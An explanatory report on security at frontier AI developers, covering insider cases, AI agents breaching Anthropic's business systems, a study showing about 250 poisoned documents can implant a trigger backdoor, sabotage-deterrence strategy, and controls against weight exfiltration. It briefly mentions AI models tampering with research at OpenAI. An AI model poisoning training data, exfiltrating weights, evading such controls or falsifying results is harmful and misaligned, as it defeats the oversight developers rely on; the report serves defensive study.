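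American officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, and the US attorney spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology", but Alfozan was not charged with spying or theft. On 24 November the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, granted him bail of $1 million over the prosecution's objection. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

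The defence had told Tse that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was assuming their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). In October, prosecutors had not said why Alfozan might have wanted the recordings.

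If OpenAI's dates are right, the device was in place for about two days, far less time than Ding spent copying files. But it could have picked up a valuable research idea in that room within a few hours.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, November 2026).

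Employees argued to top executives and the board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense.

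The most concrete complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and tangled enough that it may once have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

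OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions were evidence of a security programme "doing its job". The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

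These answers narrow the complaint without fully refuting it. Storing the weights separately protects them, but an employee who can read the code behind dozens of projects may still learn how the company trains its models. OpenAI itself seems to have thought its security could be better. According to one of the sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder.

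The sources are anonymous, and people who have left a company may judge it harshly, but their account fits one allegation in the criminal case. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, an engineer on the product team could learn about executives' travel plans by asking a chatbot. Such a tool makes loose permissions more dangerous because employees can find documents without knowing where they are stored.

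### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its researchers had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's AI agents had found a way in through commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The start-up sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and its founders had worked in the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, by Abdullahi (2026), described the intrusion as a sign of wider weaknesses in business software.

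The Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, gives the fullest account of both sides. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), summarises the newspaper's findings. The researchers reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. They did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

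Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It told federal officials and switched off the software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws.

Cathedral and Anthropic also differ on how long the intrusion took. Cathedral says that its agents found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt. Cathedral's account makes the defences look weak, while Anthropic's suggests that Cathedral got in through a supplier's software after failing to breach Anthropic's own.

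The companies also disagree about the intrusion's significance and Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, saying that flaws in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

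Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic is right that an intruder who reads salary records is still far from reaching the weights, but the Slack conversations are harder to dismiss. The hacker of 2023 also found something worth taking in a place where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. A developer that puts its strongest barriers around the weights may keep its discussions of how to build the next model in software bought from another company.

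### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no case made public since then has been a confirmed theft of weights. Ding took descriptions of machines, the Chinese laboratories collected models' answers, and Anthropic says Cathedral never reached the weights.

The nearest thing to a theft happened in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of LLaMA online. Meta had shared the language model only with approved researchers. The leaked weights came from copies Meta had handed out, so nobody had to break into the company.

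The lack of publicly known thefts of weights is limited evidence that none occurred, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. If each theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten would all stay secret about 11 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent thefts, but it can hardly exclude one or two. It is even weaker evidence if the chance of a theft becoming public was much lower, as it may be when the thief is a leading intelligence agency.

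Companies also decide which of the incidents they notice will become known.

| Case | Time before the company noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Not public | A newspaper, about 15 months after the staff |
| Ding | About 19 months from the first copying | The indictment, about three months later |
| Distillation of Claude | Not public, though Anthropic caught one campaign in progress | Anthropic's own announcement |
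| OpenAI's conference room | About two days | The criminal case, about two weeks later |
| Cathedral | Same day, according to Anthropic | A newspaper that had seen Cathedral's draft report |

The distillation case is the only one that the company itself made public first, and Anthropic had a policy argument to make. That is no reason to disbelieve Anthropic, but it suggests that the public is less likely to learn of incidents that embarrass a company than of those that serve its interests. OpenAI might have stayed silent about its 2023 breach if nobody had spoken to a reporter.

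The public record also contains little about the most capable attackers. Prosecutors have not proved that a government directed either engineer, and nobody has publicly identified the 2023 hacker. The known cases are therefore a better guide to what employees and competitors do than to what an intelligence agency could do or may already have done.

Nearly all the known losses fell on the companies, which lost research secrets, computer designs, private conversations and part of their lead over competitors. A few outsiders had their contact details exposed in the Cathedral intrusion, and Anthropic's staff had their salaries exposed. The distillation campaigns might eventually do wider harm if the resulting models have dangerous skills and weak safeguards, but nobody has publicly traced an attack on a third party to one of these models.

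## Sabotage of AI projects as threat and as deterrent, from 2025

In the public cases since 2023, people copied information from AI companies or are accused of trying to. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. For example, an attacker can corrupt a model's training data by getting material into it, which a cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent.

The damage may also stay hidden. A sabotaged model can pass its tests and misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. When a training run fails, sabotage can look like a faulty chip or a programmer's mistake. A developer that is sure of sabotage may still not know whether to blame an employee, a competitor or a state.

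A developer can still use a model that has been stolen, but sabotage may make the model worthless. If the developer finds the damage before selling the model, it loses the money it spent on the training run. Otherwise, its customers suffer as well.

### Kinds of sabotage

Training data are vulnerable to sabotage because anyone can publish on the public web and a dishonest contractor could slip bad examples into the data it supplies.

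An attacker could also sabotage an AI project through its supply chain. An AI data centre contains chips, network equipment and power equipment from many manufacturers, and it runs software that thousands of outside contributors helped to write. Any of these could contain a hidden fault that an attacker could exploit later. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, points out that a foreign state might plant such faults for use in a war. They would not hurt an AI company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for them. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that a state might only have to claim it had tampered with a rival's AI, because the rival might then hesitate to trust its own model with military work.

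Attacks on power lines, cooling systems or buildings are much easier to notice. They can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI, since a data centre may share its electricity supply with the surrounding area.

False research results are probably the hardest damage to detect. An employee who misreports an experiment could lead a laboratory to abandon a good training method or rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. Because no machine breaks down, colleagues may discover the lie only if they repeat the experiment. An AI system that helps with research could do the same, and tampering by OpenAI's own models in 2026 has made this danger less hypothetical.

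### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to think that the large amount of data used to train large models gave them some protection against corrupted data. Their experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

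Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The models were supposed to write gibberish in response to a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

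The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount, which helped separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination three times.

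A hundred documents did not implant the backdoor reliably, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The team measured success by how unpredictable a model's text became after the trigger phrase. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly worse text, and by the end of training the increase had passed 200 in every model with at least 250 poisoned documents. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least.

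A developer cannot count on clean data to dilute a small number of bad documents. A larger data set may help the attacker, because it draws on more sources where someone could insert bad documents.

The study's largest model was much smaller than a frontier model, and gibberish does little harm compared with hidden flaws in the code a model writes. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers do before they release a model. In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

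Souly and colleagues also poisoned the smaller data sets that developers use to teach a finished model how to behave. The effect was more serious than gibberish, because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would need access to a data set prepared by the developer or its contractors, which is harder than publishing something on the web.

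Anthropic thinks publishing the study helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Anthropic also believes that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them. This is reasonable, but the developer has an advantage only if it does inspect them, and ordinary tests will miss a backdoor if nobody happens to use the trigger.

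### A proposal to deter by sabotage

Some strategists see states' ability to wreck one another's AI projects as a possible source of stability. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on frontier AI development, which member countries would be willing to enforce by bombing a data centre that broke it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that states would threaten something similar without any treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

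They called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Hendrycks restated the argument later that year with a colleague, Adam Khoja. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain it, the argument has three main premises:

- A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state. It could invent weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps even disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
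- No rival could trust a promise not to use this power. Even the state's allies would have reason to worry, because it might lose control of the system.
- AI projects are easy to damage. They depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, on fragile supply chains for chips, and on companies with weak security.

If all this is true, a state that bids for superintelligence should expect others to sabotage the attempt, and may therefore decide not to try. Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival's project is finished, whereas under MAD it fires its missiles after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this early action with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

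A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each stage of this "escalation ladder" gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought such a stand-off would arise naturally but would need maintenance. They recommended that states tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and that each be able to see what the other is doing, at first through spying and later perhaps also through agreed inspections. They also advised states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could take for preparation to seize power.

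The paper therefore made both a prediction and a recommendation, and critics complained that it did not keep them separate. One reader of *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks announced the paper, thought it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same reader praised its candour about missile strikes.

### Knowing when to act

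A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. If the recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might not notice it in time. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

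Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested that threshold by shutting down its power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a recursion might look from outside like a data centre doing its usual work.

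Jason Ross Arnold focuses on this difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and equipment than its American counterparts. A state could also see a threat where there is none and attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. The spying that MAIM requires also looks much like spying to steal the technology.

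False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a state watches 1,000 large projects, of which 50 are real bids for superintelligence. If its analysts recognise 90 per cent of these and wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the others, they will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Real bids are probably much rarer than one in twenty, which would make the share of false alarms even higher.

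Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect until inspections begin. He would put the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but such a rule would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with some benefits that Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to keep.

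### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would do enough damage. Engineers can rebuild a data centre or move the work to another one. A state that expected attacks could spread its training over many sites or put its computers underground. Abecassis adds that a developer whose training run goes wrong can go back to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

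Defenders of the proposal reply that frontier AI still depends on a small number of huge sites, and that a state could threaten to attack an underground data centre during its construction. These answers are strongest for the near future and get weaker if developers learn to train good models on scattered computers.

Even effective sabotage might not lead a state to abandon its AI project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. If sabotage worked half the time, a state that carried on would still have a one-in-two chance of superintelligence, compared with no chance if it stopped.

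Hendrycks and Khoja respond that imperfect deterrence can still be useful. A state that carries on has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals threaten the most dangerous ones most severely. If it still refuses to negotiate, others will know its intentions and can consider stronger measures. Those measures would shift deterrence from denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the action succeeds. MIRI warns that MAIM might have to rely on punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

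It is also unclear whether an anonymous attack can deter anybody. Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of identifying attackers among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say this difficulty doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters a rival regardless of who is behind it. Yet they also expect early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that blames a failure on a faulty chip won't get that warning. The covert stages of the ladder can therefore be the least effective as warnings, even though they can do the most to avoid a quarrel.

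The open stages carry more obvious dangers. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that would have to change before threats to bomb one became believable.

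Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also argue that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are surely right that intelligence agencies will study how to sabotage rival projects whatever strategists write. But a policy that makes preventive attacks respectable could make it easier for a government to act on a false alarm.

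Delaney later estimated how likely the prediction was to come true, treating the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that feels threatened. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent.

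### Two American plans for secure facilities

During this debate, others studied how to make American projects harder to attack. Harris and Harris (2025) warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China might steal or cripple a superintelligence before the United States could finish it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the American firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and builders of data centres. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to see how well the sites were protected.

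They found that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, and that many of these components could be altered for spying or sabotage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years, and a national project built from today's parts might contain hidden faults from the start.

National security professionals have described how theft and sabotage might work together. In their scenario, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs. China then disrupts the laboratory's work in ways it can deny, while Chinese companies finish developing the technology. The sabotage makes the theft more valuable because China keeps the stolen lead longer if the laboratory cannot make further progress.

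Harris and Harris called the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They also reported that insiders had told them during an earlier investigation that states regularly stole the weights of leading models. Their sources are mostly anonymous, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. The reliance on Chinese components is much easier to check, and it is worrying even if the laboratories are less compromised than Harris and Harris believe.

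The report recommends new data centres with security designed in from the beginning. It also recommends that any national project include, from the start, an effort to disrupt similar projects abroad.

Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, proposed a national "sprint" of two to three years towards SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. The sprint would also cover sabotage and malicious changes to models, which RAND's 2024 report did not. The White House would coordinate it with the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

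To find out what is already inside the machines, the Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre. The government might also keep a reserve of critical parts, as it does with oil. Other agencies would develop better tools for checking software, since a leading company may have billions of lines of code. Every three months, government hackers and spies would attack important AI systems to test them.

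Nevo would start with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be more important than expected. Full-size data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 but would not require companies to use it immediately, which keeps the early burden on research low.

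### When security undermines deterrence

If nobody can sabotage a project, nobody can deter it by threatening to. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose SL5, so that rivals can watch the project and, if necessary, damage it. Those who prefer the race should, in Delaney's view, harden data centres and learn to spread training across many places.

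| Proposal | Security of a state's own projects | Treatment of rivals' projects |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No hardening that rivals could see as a bid for dominance | Threaten sabotage, in stages |
| Harris and Harris | New data centres with full security | Disrupt them from the start |
| Nevo | Develop SL5 and use it when necessary | Gather intelligence on threats; no sabotage proposed |

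Harris and Harris recommend protecting one side's project while attacking the other's, a combination that would probably alarm a rival most. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily hardened project as evidence of hostile intentions if its owner also refused to negotiate. But the owner might only want to keep out thieves, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive it had.

Weak security isn't a satisfactory answer either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage requires projects secure enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival states to observe and damage. That balance would be hard to maintain, even at SL4 on RAND's scale, which might seem about right because it should defeat criminals and most routine state operations but not a top-priority attack. A state that can get in to damage a model may also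 be able to copy it, and Russia could use a weakness left for China. AI is also making less skilled attackers more capable, so a defence that keeps criminals out this year may not next year.

A developer could instead reduce theft by protecting its weights and networks very strongly, while leaving its buildings exposed so that a rival could still threaten them. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and an act of war, because it could no longer start with a small, deniable attack.

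Agreed inspections might ease the conflict, because a rival that can see what happens inside a secure data centre has less need to break in. The inspections would have to show how a developer was using its computers without revealing its model weights or research methods.

Some researchers at RAND would rather not rely on threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres on suspicion. That depends on the breakthrough being survivable, which *Superintelligence Strategy*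 denies.

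## Limiting the damage when a theft succeeds

A developer may still be able to limit the damage after an intruder has taken control of a computer inside its research network, or after an engineer with legitimate access has agreed to work for a rival. It may be able to restrict what the thief reaches, slow down the copying or make the copy useless. Developers already use some of these measures, but others have only been proposed.

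*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan. The SL5 Task Force published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft for developers that may have to defend against the most capable states. By then the group's technical side had grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants a developer to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it working within six months of the decision.

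### Starting with what takes years

The standard builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already follow. The web version, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 entries in ten groups. Each entry reprints NIST's general rule and adds what SL5 requires. For example, NIST tells organisations to require two people's approval for certain actions but lets them choose the actions. The standard adds that those actions should include operations on protected models and on the keys that encrypt them.

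A developer could comply with all 43 and still fall short of SL5, because the draft covers only what developers have to plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and new kinds of chip. Companies can therefore use the draft to decide what to order first, but not yet to check whether they have reached SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer whose models can almost do AI research without people. They expect such a model to be worth more for research inside the company than as a customer service product, which makes it reasonable to cut the model off from the outside world. The design does not cover a copy that serves customers over the internet.

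The building rules come from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Every machine with a network path to protected material has to be in a "red zone", enclosed by unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. Red zones have soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Wireless devices and conference equipment are forbidden. The racks that process protected models have their own shielding, so the weights are still protected if the room's shielding has a gap. The rack shielding weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

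The rules for equipment are also written on the assumption that some parts will fail. Developers would inspect components for tampering and, where possible, buy critical ones from several suppliers. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. Developers would also have to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is being designed, because nobody can add the required security features to a finished one.

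Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. The company would check employees' backgrounds before giving them access, then repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Only people at the fifth level could enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present there at all times.

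Vetting may be the weakest part of the plan. A private company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors its staff. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a nation-state, or whether the government would have to help. They also leave open how much assurance a company gets from certifying its own buildings, which the draft would allow.

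### Separate enclaves for the weights

Protected work would take place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, smaller "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the machines that train, run, modify or study the model. An intruder who took over the rest of the network might get research code and results, but would still have to break into an enclave to reach the weights.

This separation makes some research slower. Developers have to test and digitally sign all code before it runs inside an enclave, so nobody may write code there and try it out immediately. Researchers can work faster in the wider network, where AI models may also run experiments on confined machines. The separation therefore slows research that examines a model's weights, including much of the work on how models reason, more than research that only needs the model's answers.

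Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the permitted connections would travel on encrypted drives. A developer that trains one model across several sites might have to stop or find a new method, such as exchanging updates by courier once a day. Thiergart and colleagues call that idea speculative. They have asked for evidence on whether encryption could make a long-distance connection safe enough, because the answer could change the rule.

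### A physical cap on outgoing data

Each enclave would also have a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. The limit would hold even if an intruder controlled every computer in the enclave undetected. Because the weights are so large, copying them out at the limited rate would take a long time.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which the thief can send them out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of a model with 1 terabyte of weights and a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need about a day. They propose checks on outgoing answers that would limit the thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, so the theft would take more than 200 days. They tested the checks on models far smaller than frontier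 ones, and assumed that the thief had not compromised the computer doing the checking and had no other way to get data out.

A delay gives the developer time to notice the theft and makes the stolen model less valuable. In the table, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. The model cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one falls fourfold a year, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimated.

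| Data the thief can send per day | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time | Cost of training an equal model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 99% | $100 million |
| 50 gigabytes | 20 days | 82% | $93 million |
| 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 13% | $47 million |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | Less than 0.01% | $2 million |

At this rate of detection, a limit of 50 gigabytes a day achieves little by itself, even though it makes the theft take 20 times as long as it would with no limit. At 5 gigabytes a day, the thief will probably be caught, and a thief who isn't caught ends up with a model worth about half as much. Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish between thefts that finish before anyone can react, those that take days or weeks, and those so slow that the model may be worthless by the end.

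In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues found that this margin is smaller than defenders had assumed. A developer should therefore set its limit well below what the full size of the weights suggests.

The SL5 Standard gives no figure for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the thieves the developer expects. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Developers could keep those outputs small by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only a summary, or by removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

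The same assumption is harder to satisfy for a model with many customers. In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considered a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each come to 800 trillion tokens. The developer could reduce the traffic by placing a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model would predict the stronger one's output, so only the corrections would have to cross. If these came to a tenth of a bit per token, all eight billion books would need 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The developer could then limit total outgoing data to less than a thief would need to copy the full weights.

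But the result depends heavily on how well the weaker model predicts. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. In Redwood Research's small experiment, the corrections came to less than one bit per token, but the post's author doubted they would fall below a tenth of a bit without further measures. The author, who was not a security specialist, gave upload limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

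In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become strict enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights unnoticed. Just introducing them forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect intrusions.

Even with an outbound cap, someone who controls the machines could use the model where it is, without its safeguards, and send out only the answers. Redwood's author considered this much less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious danger. The cap also doesn't stop a person from carrying a drive out of the building.

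### Dividing knowledge among staff

A cap can't stop people from leaking ideas, so a developer has to limit how many each person knows. If a company has ten valuable training methods and every researcher knows all of them, one disloyal researcher can reveal the complete set. If each researcher knows only two, a rival needs at least five accomplices to get all ten.

For weights, the aim of compartments is to reduce the number of people who can reach the file, because anyone who steals it has the finished model, even if they know little about how it was trained. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team should look for access that the company can withdraw.

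The main drawback of compartments is that they hinder research. People who can't see each other's work may repeat it, and they are less likely to notice a colleague's mistake or combine two ideas. Some people also have to work across compartments, and a thief will learn more from one of these people than from several specialists.

Governments have divided secrets this way for decades, so the method is mature, though AI companies apply it unevenly. Compartments need maintenance, because each exception for an urgent project gives somebody more access. After a leak, a company that has maintained its compartments can also work out which secrets the leaker knew and who else had access to them.

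### Approval by more than one person

Requiring a second person's approval limits what a single disloyal employee, or a thief with one employee's login, can do with the weights. Suppose 20 people have access and each has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. There is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is disloyal, but only a 1.7 per cent chance that at least two are. These figures assume that the employees' loyalties are independent, but a recruiter who has won over one employee may use that person to approach another.

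Anthropic reported in 2025 that an employee who needs access to its model weights has to present a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The SL5 Standard would also require one of the two people to be at the highest sensitivity level. A developer could enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between them, so that neither could act alone.

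Requiring approval is less of a burden than compartments because it affects only a few operations. But the work must wait for an approver, which may be dangerous in an emergency, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

The two-person approval rule works only if nobody can get around the approval system, and it does not stop an intruder who takes over an employee's computer after the approval. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 protections, it did not claim that they would stop states that targeted the company or insiders with permission to request access to the weights. Two-person approval is a mature practice, but Anthropic evidently did not consider it sufficient against those attackers.

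### Weights that run only on approved chips

Another approach is to encrypt the weights so that a thief who copies the file can't use it without the key. The developer releases the key only to a chip that can prove it is genuine and running approved software. The proof relies on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Once the chip has the key, it decrypts the weights internally and keeps the rest of the computer from reading them.

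*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model more closely to its hardware. The developer can use a chip's tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint and prepare the weights so that they work correctly only on that chip. A manufacturer can also build the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. This leaves no separate file to copy, but the developer can't correct or improve the model without making new chips, which would be an expensive restriction on a model that may be out of date within a year.

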